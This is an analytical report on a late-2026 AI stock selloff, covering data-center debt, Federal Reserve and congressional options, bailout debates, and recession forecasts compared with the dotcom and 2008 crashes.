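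The comparison with subprime is partly right. In both cases the original lender can pass the risk to investors who know less about the borrower. But subprime bonds combined thousands of home loans that few buyers examined. A bond like Blue Owl's depends on one building and one tenant, so investors can judge it more easily, but they lose a lot if that tenant fails. *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, calls AI debt "concentrated, lumpy" for a similar reason.

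The potential losses are also much smaller than in the 2008 financial crisis. If AI-related debt totals $2 trillion, borrowers default on 30% of it and lenders recover half of the defaulted debt, lenders would lose $300 billion, or about 0.9% of US GDP. In April 2009 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that losses on US loans and securities would reach $2.7 trillion, or nearly a fifth of US GDP at the time. Even if every AI borrower defaulted and lenders recovered half, the loss would be about 3% of GDP.

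A small total can still be dangerous. There were only about $1.3 trillion of subprime mortgages in 2007, but the losses spread because banks and funds had bought mortgage bonds with very short-term loans, and lenders stopped renewing those loans when they couldn't tell who was in trouble. Insurers, pension funds and many private credit funds have longer to repay the people who gave them money, so AI losses would probably emerge more slowly, unless banks or hedge funds have made large short-term bets that aren't yet visible.

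Other researchers are more worried than Bivens. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Levy Economics Institute paper, Wray (2026) argues that AI's fragile financing looks much more like financing before 2008 than during the dotcom boom. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, makes a similar argument, citing opaque financing and the economy's heavy reliance on AI investment. Both came out by March, before the worst signs of strain. They are right that financing has become riskier since the boom began, but neither the known amounts nor the slow withdrawals from most funds suggest a crisis on the scale of 2008.

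Central banks have warned of this risk but have not predicted a crisis. In December 2025 the Bank of England expected outside investors to finance about half of AI infrastructure spending over the next five years, mostly through debt. It warned that losses on that debt could threaten financial stability if share prices fell. The BIS issued its own warning in June 2026, which Fortune (2026) covered. At that time lenders were charging risky borrowers unusually little, despite the oil shock from the war with Iran. By November they were charging AI borrowers much more, which makes new loans safer for lenders but harder for borrowers to repay.

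### Which exposures remain hidden

Nobody outside the companies involved can trace all of this debt. The largest gap in public information is in private credit, where funds don't have to publish each loan's terms or explain how they value it. Banks report what they lend to investment funds, but not how much of that money ends up in data centers. Insurers list many of their investments, but if they invest through a fund or a specially created company, the listing may not identify the data center's tenant.

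Some technology companies also keep data center debt off their own balance sheets. In October 2025, Meta and Blue Owl set up a joint venture to develop a $27 billion campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture. The venture borrows the money, and Meta rents the site. Meta discloses its lease and guarantees, but its reported debt is less than the total it has promised to pay.

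It is also unclear who has sold the default insurance on AI companies. Public figures show what a swap on CoreWeave costs, but not whether any one firm has sold too many. In 2008 the insurer AIG had sold so much protection on mortgage bonds that it couldn't meet its obligations, and the government rescued it. In June, Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Endorses the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) backed a bill that would require more disclosure about AI financing, arguing that private funds can borrow too much while keeping the details from regulators and the public.

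## Whether the Federal Reserve and the government could soften a downturn

If the selloff pushed the economy toward a recession, the Federal Reserve could lower interest rates, and the government could cut taxes, spend more or rescue companies. These steps were harder than usual in late 2026. The Fed was about to raise rates because inflation was too high. The federal deficit was already above 6% of GDP, and from January a Republican president and a Democratic Congress would have to agree on any large program. Help would still be likely in a severe recession, but it could come late.

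### How the Fed usually responds to a market fall

The Fed sets the interest rate on overnight loans between banks. When it lowers that rate, most other borrowing gets cheaper, so companies invest more and households buy more homes and cars. Share prices also tend to rise, because bonds and savings accounts then pay less. Many investors expect the Fed to cut rates whenever markets fall far enough. They call this expectation the "Fed put", after the put option, a contract that lets its owner sell shares at a fixed price however far they have fallen.

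Congress has told the Fed to keep prices stable and employment high. Supporting the stock market is not part of that mandate, but a large fall in share prices can be an early sign of a recession. Irwin (2026), in *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes*, lists 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019 as years when market turmoil led the Fed to lower rates or put off raising them. In 2016 and 2019 the decision was easy because inflation was below the Fed's 2% target. By November 2026, inflation had been above the target for nearly six years.

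### Why inflation limited the Fed in November

The Fed cut rates three times in 2025. In September 2026, after President Trump had spent months demanding a cut, its rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise rates for the first time since July 2023 (Rogers, 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*). Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed as chair earlier that year, cited a strengthening economy, high inflation and geopolitical "hot spots" (EY, 2026, *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16*).

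On 28 October, three weeks after share prices peaked, the Federal Reserve left its policy rate at 3.75% to 4%. The vote was 10 to 2, and both dissenters wanted an increase. Eastmoney's *美联储10月会议纪要：几乎所有官员认为仍需进一步加息 AI投资风险受关注* (2026) reports that nearly all officials thought further increases might be appropriate. Most of those who preferred to wait wanted more data first, including data on whether AI investment would hold up.

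AI was contributing to inflation. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that data center construction had raised demand for chips, electronic parts, electricity and copper, and that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Oil was also expensive. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose to $95.82 a barrel on 12 November as hopes of a deal with Iran faded, Xinhua reported. The yield on 10-year government bonds reached 5.1% the same day. Mortgage rates and companies' long-term borrowing costs follow that yield more closely than they follow the Fed's own rate.

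A slump in data center building would relieve some of this pressure by making chips and electricity cheaper, which would give the Fed more room to cut interest rates. Oil prices would respond much less, because they depended mostly on the war.

### What investors expected the Fed to do

Traders bet on the Fed's decisions with futures contracts, and the prices imply a chance for each outcome. The chance of an increase at the meeting of 8–9 December rose during the selloff:

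| Date | Quarter-point increase | Half-point increase | Average increase expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | 72.8% | Taken as zero | 0.182 points |
| 13 November | 89.7% | 10.3% | 0.276 points |
| 18 November | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.271 points |
| 3 December | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.269 points |
| 4 December | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0.264 points |

The day after the record market loss, markets put the chance of a December Federal Reserve rate increase at 72.8% (EconoTimes' *Markets Put December Fed Increase Odds at 72.8% Before Jobs Report* (2026)). Later that day the government reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, 100,000 more than forecasters expected, and the chance rose to nearly 80% (EconoTimes' *Strong October Payrolls Lift Bets on December Fed Rate Increase* (2026)). High inflation figures followed, and by 12 November the chance of a quarter-point increase was about 91%.

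From 13 November, traders saw practically no chance that the Fed would leave rates alone. The later changes in the table, which ends with figures from EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026), show only shifts between a smaller increase and a larger one. The average increase that traders expected fell by about a hundredth of a percentage point over three weeks that included the worst of the selloff and the news that payrolls had shrunk in November.

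The selloff may have had more effect on expectations for 2027. By 4 December investors were betting on fewer rate increases that year, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week’s Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026). But Tim Duy, chief US economist at SGH Macro Advisors, told clients that if inflation stayed above target, markets would have to get considerably worse to prevent increases in January and March.

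### What Fed officials said

Fed officials had been discussing a possible crash in AI stocks for months. At their July meeting they considered whether lower profit forecasts for technology companies could cause a broad selloff and strain the most exposed financial institutions, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The risk came up again in the October minutes, and the European Central Bank raised it in November (Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026)).

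On 10 November Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that disappointing returns on AI could cause a large fall in share prices. She added that complex financing made it harder to judge whether the companies on the other side of a deal could pay, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

Warsh went a little further on 16 November, telling a conference in San Francisco that falling share prices could lead to "an economic slowdown and a more notable rise in unemployment." Fed staff had begun to study such scenarios. But Warsh did not say how the Fed would respond and did not mention inflation, as Rugaber noted. Warsh had previously argued that AI could make the economy efficient enough to allow lower rates. On 13 November the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, had pointed out that AI could instead push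 rates up, because companies would want to borrow more to invest if it raised productivity.

These remarks all came before the market's low on 20 November, and none of them promised help to shareholders.

### What the Fed could do in a recession

A recession would make it easier for the Fed to cut rates, because people who lose their jobs spend less and companies then find it harder to raise prices. With its rate at around 4%, the Fed could cut by about four percentage points before reaching zero. In 2007 and 2008 it cut by about five points, and the recession was still severe. Rate cuts take a year or more to have their full effect, so if the Fed waited for inflation to fall first, its cuts would do more to help the recovery than to prevent the downturn.

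Long-term rates may not fall when the Fed cuts its short-term rate. Between September and December 2024, the Fed cut by one percentage point, yet the 10-year Treasury yield rose by almost as much. If investors worry about inflation or government debt, a Fed cut may do little to lower mortgage rates.

Irwin suggests that the Fed made it harder for itself to wait for clearer evidence by cutting rates in 2025 and then not raising them in the summer of 2026. This was less obvious in June 2026, when nine of the 18 officials who submitted forecasts still saw no need for an increase that year (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed minutes*).

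Inflation is less of an obstacle to emergency loans. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed both offered banks emergency loans and raised interest rates. It could do this again if losses on data center debt caused a panic. Since 2010, however, the law has let the Fed make emergency loans outside the banking system only through programs that are open to many borrowers and approved by the Treasury secretary, and it bars loans to insolvent companies. The Fed could therefore lend to solvent insurers or funds that were short of cash, but it couldn't rescue an individual neocloud that had gone bankrupt.

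### What Congress and the president could do

Some government help needs no vote. In a recession people pay less tax and more of them claim unemployment benefits, which supports their spending. Anything beyond that requires a decision:

| Measure | How it helps | Who has to agree | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cuts or checks | Households have more to spend | Congress and the president | Adds to the deficit, and to inflation if it is still high |
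| Public spending | The government hires people and buys goods | Congress and the president | The parties want to fund different things, and projects start slowly |
| Loan guarantees | Lenders charge less because the government covers defaults | Congress, unless an existing program applies | Taxpayers bear the losses |
| Equity stakes | A company gets cash without more debt | Congress, unless an agency already has the money | Taxpayers may overpay, and the government becomes both owner and regulator |
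| Direct rescue | A failing company keeps operating or its creditors get paid | Congress, for any large sum | Voters dislike it, and lenders may take more risk next time |

A deficit of 6% of GDP is about $2 trillion a year. A stimulus worth 1% of GDP would add $330 billion in borrowing, and at 5.1% the interest would be about $17 billion a year, which the government could afford. The greater danger is that investors would demand higher yields on everything else it borrows, or that the Fed would raise rates to offset the extra spending.

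Divided government makes agreement slower but not impossible. In March 2020 Trump, a Republican Senate and a Democratic House agreed on about $2 trillion of relief within weeks. In September 2008 the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, then passed a revised version four days later, after share prices had plunged. Both deals came after the emergency was obvious, and an 11.6% fall in the S&P 500 is far from an emergency of that kind.

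A president can arrange guarantees and equity stakes alone more easily than checks for households. They may add little to the deficit at first, and some agencies already have the authority and money for them. In August 2025, the Trump administration used funds that Congress had already approved to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A large deficit and a hostile Congress would therefore limit checks for households more than they would limit support for particular companies.

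### What Krugman, Bernstein and Furman expected

On 12 November, in *bubbel trubbel*, Krugman (2026) discussed a possible crash with Jason Furman and Jared Bernstein, the former chair of President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. According to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026), Krugman predicted that if a bust came within two years, there would be no fiscal response because the White House and Congress wouldn't be able to agree on one. Bernstein pointed to the size of the deficit.

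Furman refused to predict what Trump would do. He said Trump had acted aggressively during the COVID pandemic and might want to sign stimulus checks again. Furman's caution is reasonable given what happened in 2020, when Trump and House Democrats both had reasons to send people money. Krugman's forecast seems more likely to be right in a mild recession, when each party could blame the other.

Companies usually rehire after a recession, but Furman said that this time they might use AI to do the work of the people they had laid off. "That terrifies me," he said. He was talking about jobs, although Raw Story's headline gives the impression that Trump's response terrified the economists. If companies did replace workers with AI, lower rates and stimulus checks would still raise spending, but companies could meet the demand without hiring many people back. Laid-off workers would then need longer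 unemployment benefits or retraining, which Congress would have to approve.

### Trump's intervention at Nvidia

Trump had already intervened during the selloff, without spending public money, by calling for Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The board had rejected Huang's offer to return, but reversed itself within days, on 23 November, the day after Trump last called for it. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026) in the Associated Press report *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

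Trump would not say whether he had called into the board's meeting. Semafor reported that he had, and a White House spokesman said the president was "totally involved", according to *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). Nvidia acknowledged relying on senior officials' assurances that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. The Justice Department was still investigating the Singapore company at the center of the affair for possible breaches of export controls.

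The Trump administration tried to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO partly for economic reasons. Trump wrote that the country needed Huang in charge for the success of "not only the Company, but the American Economy." CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) describes a weekend of planning by administration officials, who cited economic concerns.

Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so the jump in its share price that day was worth more than $900 billion on paper, though the shares fell again the next day. Few government measures have raised share prices so much at so little cost. But it worked because investors were worried about who ran Nvidia, and the president could influence that. Trump can't persuade a neocloud's lenders or OpenAI's customers in the same way. The episode may also encourage investors to expect political help for other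 large AI companies. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, promised to investigate, which won't help the two parties cooperate on a rescue.

### The case against rescuing AI companies

Baker argues that the government should let overextended AI companies go bankrupt. Bankruptcy wipes out the shareholders, but any useful part of the business can keep running while a court settles its debts. Another company can buy a failed owner's data center, probably at a price that makes it easier to run at a profit.

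Baker would treat lenders much the same way. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, would take over failed banks, remove their managers and keep customers' money available. Baker would let insurers go bankrupt too, but the federal government would ensure that most people with annuities were paid in full, because Baker considers many state guaranty funds far too small. People who lost money on shares in their retirement accounts would not be compensated, since they had accepted the risk in return for the gains.

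Baker wants the government to replace the lost demand by running large deficits to pay for education, health care, childcare and clean energy. That spending could raise inflation in an economy like November's. Baker answers that a government can spend freely when many workers and factories are idle, as they would be after a crash of the size he has in mind.

The House Progressive Caucus put "no bailouts" at the top of its list of demands in October. In *Brace for Impact*, the Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform propose steps to stop ordinary people from bearing the costs of a crash. Polychroniou (2026) reports in *Taxpayers Must Not Be on the Hook* that Gerald Epstein, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thinks the administration's close ties to AI firms make a bailout request more likely.

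The government also has reason to refuse because a rescue could lead lenders to expect another and check less carefully whether borrowers can repay. If lenders had counted on a rescue in 2026, they would have charged CoreWeave and Oracle less interest, and both could have borrowed more. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had already ruled out a federal rescue in November 2025, saying that if one leading AI lab failed, others would take its place.

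### The case for rescuing lenders or suppliers

The best-known defenders of rescues are the officials who carried them out in 2008. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed, and the Treasury secretaries Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner argued in their book *Firefighting* (2019) that letting large lenders fail in a panic costs the public far more than saving them. Their main example is the investment bank Lehman Brothers. After it went bankrupt, investors pulled money out of funds and banks that had little to do with it, and ordinary companies struggled to borrow.

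The economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated in 2010 that US GDP that year would have been about 11.5% lower without the whole government response, including the Fed's. They estimated that fiscal stimulus alone raised GDP by only 3.4%, and they thought the financial measures had done more. Baker rejects the claim that the bailouts prevented a second Great Depression, arguing that enough public spending could have ended one. Both views could be right, since Blinder and Zandi did not test a much larger stimulus. The rescues cost less than most people expected because most of the companies repaid the money. The Congressional Budget Office put the final cost of the $700 billion program at about $31 billion.

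Another argument for government aid applies to companies that others depend on. In 2008 Alan Mulally, who ran Ford, supported aid for his competitors General Motors and Chrysler. All three bought from the same parts makers, so one bankruptcy could have stopped production at the others. The government eventually put both companies through bankruptcy and lent them the money to keep operating, because private lenders wouldn't. Baker's proposal may need similar loans, as a bankrupt company still has to pay its staff and its electricity bill.

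This argument is weaker for AI companies. Nvidia is the closest to an irreplaceable supplier, but it was highly profitable and needed no rescue. CoreWeave was much more fragile, but stronger companies could take over its data centers. The case for rescuing lenders depends on whether losses would reach banks or other institutions that can face sudden withdrawals. Most of the known AI debt belongs to investors who can't demand their money back quickly, so the government has time to let companies fail in an orderly way.

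Baker's approach also depends on Congress spending heavily and soon. If Krugman is right that Congress wouldn't, the Fed and the president would have to act mostly without it, and their tools are better suited to helping lenders and companies than households.

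## How likely a recession is

Most forecasters in November and early December 2026 expected the US economy to keep growing through 2027, at about 2% to 2.7%. The best-known warnings were about 2028 or later, or about a much deeper fall in share prices than November's. The chance of a recession starting within a year was probably about one in five, slightly higher than in an average year.

### What forecasters expected for 2027

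On 18 November Goldman Sachs forecast US growth of 2.7% for 2027, when the average forecast was 2.2%, according to *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026). Goldman expected consumer spending and business investment to outweigh weak housing and trade. By 2 December other large banks were forecasting 1.9% to 2.5%, down from 2.6% in 2026, according to *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They thought AI investment had passed its fastest growth and tax cuts would help less. JPMorgan's economists compared the economy to a single-engine plane, where any doubt about the engine matters more, but they expected only a mild slowdown in AI spending.

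The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast on 4 December that the US economy would grow 2.4% in 2027. That was 0.3 percentage points above its September forecast, according to *经合组织上调今明两年全球增长预期* (2026), a 财联社 report carried by Eastmoney. The OECD raised its forecast partly because of strong third-quarter data from before the selloff, but it evidently didn't think the selloff outweighed those data.

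Capital Economics was more pessimistic about shares but still didn't expect a recession. On 6 November its chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, predicted that AI investment would grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10% in 2028, according to *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026). Redwood expected the S&P 500 to end 2027 at about 6,500, which is 17% below its October peak and lower than it went in November.

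Even this would not be enough to cause a recession, according to Redwood's estimates. Rising AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, and a 10% fall in that investment would subtract about 0.1. The past year's rise in share prices added about 0.4 points, and a selloff would subtract a similar amount. If both boosts disappeared and both declines happened in the same year, growth would be 1.2 points lower, at 1.4% instead of 2.6%. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) adds that data center projects take years to finish and that technology companies have hired relatively few people. But Capital Economics' forecast assumes that demand for AI services holds up.

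A survey of economists by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School, dated 30 November, found little concern about a recession in the near future. The most common answer for when the next one would start was 2029 or later, and the economists considered a collapse in AI spending the likeliest cause (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). Their choice of cause is more informative than the date, because "2029 or later" covers an unlimited number of years and would attract many answers in any survey. Menzie Chinn, who writes Econbrowser, noted that a collapse in AI spending would be hard to separate from a stock market crash, and that he could easily imagine larger shocks to financing than the forecasts assumed.

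### What the published odds measure

The New York Fed put the chance of a recession before October 2027 at 12.4%, as Pringle reports. Its model uses only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates on government debt. When short-term rates are higher, investors usually expect the Fed to cut them because the economy is weakening. In November 2026 long-term rates were higher, so the model gave low odds. It doesn't directly account for share prices or AI companies' debts, and it was badly wrong in 2023, when it gave odds of about 70% for a recession that never came.

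For comparison, twelve US recessions have started since the Second World War, or about one every seven years. Without considering the current economy, the chance of one starting in any given year is therefore about 15%.

Traders on the prediction market Kalshi were even calmer, putting the chance of a recession in 2026 at almost zero on 8 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026). But the year had less than eight weeks left and the economy had grown in every quarter so far, so these odds are almost no use for judging the effects of the selloff.

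### What a deeper crash would do

Several institutions have estimated the effects of a more serious crash, without saying how likely one is. The OECD estimated that lasting high energy prices combined with an AI-driven stock market crash would lower world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (2026). The OECD's main forecast was 3.3% for both years, so the world economy would still grow by about 2.6% in 2027 and 2.7% in 2028.

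Ana Galvao, an economist at Bloomberg, modeled a 20% fall in US shares together with much greater uncertainty, more expensive credit and a temporary halt to data center investment. In this scenario, world GDP would be 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and US growth would nearly stop, according to 第一财经's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？OECD这么估算* (2026). Galvao warned that losses would be larger if the crash disrupted banks. In September, before the selloff, the rating agency Fitch thought a sharp market fall and a retreat from AI investment could push the United States into recession and world growth below 1% in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *AI-driven market correction could push US into recession, global growth below 1%* (2026).

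These scenarios help to estimate the overall chance of a recession:

Chance of recession = (chance of a crash × chance of recession after a crash) + (chance of no crash × chance of recession anyway)

Suppose the chance of a bear market within a year is 20%, and the chance of a recession is 50% if there is a bear market and 10% if there isn't. The overall chance of a recession is then 10% + 8%, or 18%. If the chance of a bear market is 40%, the overall chance rises to 26%. These inputs are judgments, but they have some historical support. By the usual count, the S&P 500 has had twelve bear markets since 1945, and seven of them came with a recession.

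*Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which the interviewer made a stronger claim to Senator Sanders, that stopping all AI data centers tomorrow would cause an immediate recession. Sanders didn't dispute it and replied that the companies should have thought of that before investing so much. The direct loss of construction and equipment spending would probably not be enough to cause a recession, since so much of the equipment is imported. Galvao's scenario suggests that a halt would cause one only if it came with a severe market crash or a banking problem.

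### The warnings from Gensler, Pearce and Kotlikoff

Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under President Biden, told CNN on 16 November that AI was "already a bubble" and that the only question was whether "it's a soft recession or something more dramatic." He thought the downturn would start before the November 2028 election (Wilkins, 2026). He based his argument on history. Investors paid for electricity networks in the 1920s and internet cables in the 1990s long before the revenue arrived, and eventually they cut back.

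Gensler expected a recession like the one after the dotcom boom and milder than the one in 2008, according to 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判* (2026). He thought big technology companies would probably survive, but companies that rent out computing power could go bankrupt because lenders had lent them too much, too quickly. In another interview, he expected "some breakage" in "the next 18 to 30 months", according to Power and Consequences (2026), in *Agents of Tech*.

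Gensler gave no probability. If the chance of a recession is 15% in an ordinary year, it is about 28% over two years, so a forecast like this has a fair chance of coming true even if AI plays no part in the recession. The forecast is worth testing because of its claim about who would fail.

Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics forecast another strong year in 2027 but thought the next recession would be "deeper and more painful" because the government could afford less support. Pearce also saw weaker hiring by small firms, but the payroll company ADP found that small businesses added 28,000 jobs in October, more than the 24,000 added by large employers. Pringle cites Goldman's figures that companies had issued $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 and would issue another $420 billion in 2027.

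Pearce's most distinctive argument is that the job losses from adopting AI could arrive all at once in the next recession, because companies tend to reorganize their staff in downturns. Jason Furman similarly feared that companies might not rehire.

The Economic Policy Institute's event announcement *The next recession* describes the economy as running on "just one engine", AI building, and warns that a recession could come quickly if it falters. That is more alarming than the work of the institute's own economist Josh Bivens, who thought the effect of AI spending on growth was overstated. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said in November that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg." Applied to the United States, these descriptions exaggerate the dependence on AI if Furman's model is correct and AI building and the accompanying rise in share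 prices account for only about an eighth of recent growth. They fit Taiwan much better, since Capital Economics expected the AI slowdown to reduce growth there by about 3 points in 2027.

Laurence Kotlikoff's warning of 1 November is the most severe, because he describes a panic like that of 2008. OpenAI has ordered about $300 billion of computing services from Oracle. If OpenAI couldn't pay, the losses could reach life insurers that have lent to the data centers. Kotlikoff thinks customers might then rush to cash in their policies. They could have withdrawn about $6 trillion in 2008, and the total is probably well above that now. Federal deposit insurance doesn't cover this money.

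This is a weakness in the view that insurers have decades to repay their customers. Runs on life insurers have happened, as in 1991, when customers of Executive Life and Mutual Benefit withdrew money until regulators stepped in. But many policies charge customers for leaving early, and AI loans are probably a small part of what insurers own, since private credit funds had lent AI companies only a little over $200 billion by January. A general run would happen only if losses at a few firms made customers lose confidence in the whole industry. That is possible, but Kotlikoff doesn't show that it is likely.

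### Krugman's argument that shares are too expensive

Paul Krugman's case that AI shares are in a bubble relies on the Buffett indicator, the ratio of the total value of US shares to GDP. The indicator doesn't require a forecast of AI companies' revenue, which Krugman doubts he could make well. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, he considers two things that could justify the high ratio.

GDP would take many years to catch up with share prices unless the economy grew much faster. If shares are worth $80 trillion and GDP is $33 trillion, the ratio between them is 2.4. Suppose a normal ratio is 1.5, roughly its level at the dotcom peak. To reach that without a fall in share prices, GDP would have to rise to $53 trillion in today's money, which would take about 22 years at 2.2% growth. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD thinks wider use of AI could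 raise yearly productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Even the full 0.6 points would only shorten the wait to about 17 years. Krugman noted that US productivity was growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average.

Alternatively, companies could keep more of what the economy produces. If after-tax profits are 12% of GDP when the ratio is 1.5, they would have to be about 19% to support a ratio of 2.4. That would move about $2.4 trillion a year to shareholders, mostly from workers. Krugman thinks some shift of this kind is plausible, because AI needs a lot of equipment and relatively little labor, and workers' share of national income has already fallen.

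Even if total profits rose that much, today's AI companies might not earn them. Open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, do most of what the best models do at a fraction of the price. Older models are also good enough for most uses. In the conversation of 12 November, Furman pointed out that a customer who tells Claude its bills are too high may get instructions for moving to ChatGPT. Krugman suggests that the hyperscalers, which investors have been treating as future Microsofts, might instead end up like WorldCom, the telephone company that went bankrupt in 2002.

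The Buffett indicator is a poor guide to when share prices will fall. It passed its dotcom peak by 2021, and anyone who sold then missed large gains. It also compares the market value of American companies, which reflects their worldwide profits, with the output of the United States alone, so it tends to rise as those companies earn more abroad. It is better evidence that shares had a long way to fall than that they would fall soon or that the fall would cause a recession.

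### The case that AI companies are worth their price

The main reply is that revenue was growing about as fast as it needed to. Redwood calculated that AI companies' sales to outside customers must grow tenfold by 2030 to justify their planned spending. That is about 78% a year over four years. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in November 2026, well above that rate, though it barely grew in the last two months of that period.

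AI models were also improving quickly. Furman compared them to cars that used to go 200 miles an hour and now go 1,000, but said most drivers don't need the faster one. People may gain little from a better model, and pay little extra for it, if an older one already meets their needs.

Furman was wary of calling a bubble because he had mistakenly decided that Tesla was one in April 2017, when it was worth more than Ford or General Motors but made far fewer cars. Its shares have risen about 2,000% since. He also told Krugman that a small chance of enormous success can justify a high price. If a company has a 5% chance of being worth $20 trillion and is otherwise worthless, a fair price is $1 trillion. If investors then lower their estimate of that chance to 4%, the company loses a fifth of its value. AI stocks can therefore fall sharply even if their original prices were reasonable.

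None of the three economists was certain whether AI was a bubble. Jared Bernstein called it "probably a bubble" and worried about the growing use of debt, but expected AI to raise productivity considerably. Furman wouldn't argue strongly either way. Krugman saw a lack of the popular excitement that accompanied earlier bubbles. In the late 1990s, for example, bars showed financial news instead of sports.

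Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, thought the selloff might be only a correction. According to 财联社, he said chipmakers were cheaper than the wider market relative to their profits. But those profits were at a record and could fall. A $100 share that earns $10 looks cheap at ten times earnings, but if earnings drop to $3, the same price is 33 times earnings.

### How the dotcom crash unfolded

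The Nasdaq fell 78% in the dotcom crash, from a close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114 on 9 October 2002. Krugman puts the fall at 70%. The S&P 500, which contained many companies outside technology, fell 49%.

The Nasdaq crashed in several stages. It lost 37% by late May 2000 and then gained 35% by mid-July. It ended the year at about half its peak, kept falling until April 2001 and fell again after the attacks of 11 September. It then rose 45% by early January 2002 before its last long decline.

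Krugman thought that by 23 November 2026 the fall in AI stocks was roughly comparable to the start of the dot-com crash. The S&P 500 fell by nearly the same amount in both periods, 11.2% between 24 March and 14 April 2000 and 11.6% in the autumn of 2026. By 1 September 2000 the index had recovered to within half a percent of its record, before falling much further, so its recovery since 20 November 2026 is little evidence that the worst is over. The Nasdaq's falls were less similar. It had already lost 34% by mid-April 2000, far more than it lost in 2026.

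The recession began in March 2001, a year after the market peak. It lasted eight months, and GDP fell by less than half a percent. But employers kept cutting jobs until the summer of 2003, and unemployment didn't return to its 2000 low until 2018, as Pearce noted. If a recession also followed the October 2026 peak by a year, it would start around October 2027.

The government also had more room to respond in 2001. It began the year with a budget surplus, the Fed cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75%, and house building supported the economy. In late 2026 the deficit was large, the Fed was about to raise rates, and housing was weak, with mortgage rates near 7%.

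### 2008 and the market falls without a recession

| Market fall | S&P 500, peak to low | Time taken | Recession | Fall in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 34% | 3 months | None until July 1990 | None |
| 2000–02 | 49% | 30 months | March to November 2001 | Under 0.5% |
| 2007–09 | 57% | 17 months | December 2007 to June 2009 | About 4% |
| 2022 | 25% | 9 months | None | Slight, early in the year |
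| October–November 2026 | 12% | 6 weeks | Too early to know | Too early to know |

The S&P 500 fell nearly as far in the dotcom crash as in the 2007–09 crash, but GDP fell far less, which suggests that the state of lenders matters more than the loss on shares. Known AI debts are much smaller than the mortgage debts of 2008, so the dotcom crash is the better comparison unless hidden borrowing turns out to be large.

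In the 1987 crash, stocks fell more than 20% in one day. The Fed quickly offered banks cash and let interest rates fall, and the economy grew by about 4% in 1988. Companies had not built far more than they could use in the previous years, so they had little investment to cut afterwards.

The 2022 fall in stocks resembles the 2026 one more closely. Technology shares led the decline while inflation was high and the Fed was raising rates. Stocks fell further in 2022 than in November 2026, yet US unemployment stayed below 4%. The economy was better protected then, because households had large savings left from the pandemic. In 2026 the OECD warned that many had been using up their savings to keep spending and that "buffers" against a shock were "now wearing thin."

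### What the data since the selloff can show

Unemployment was 4.0% in November, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Payrolls grew by 165,000 in October, so the average gain over the two months was about 80,000. The margin of error for a single month is more than 100,000 either way, so payrolls could have grown modestly in November or fallen more sharply than reported.

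The timing is a greater problem, because the government asks employers about the pay period that includes the 12th of the month and households about the week that includes it. Most of the answers for November therefore describe the labor market before the worst week of the selloff. A company that decided on 20 November to freeze hiring would first affect the figures for December, which come out in January.

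The Sahm rule, a common early warning, also showed nothing unusual, with readings of zero in September and October. It compares the three-month average unemployment rate with the lowest such average of the previous year, and a rise of 0.5 percentage points suggests that a recession has started. With unemployment around 4%, the average would have to reach about 4.5% to trigger the rule, which would normally take several months of clearly rising unemployment.

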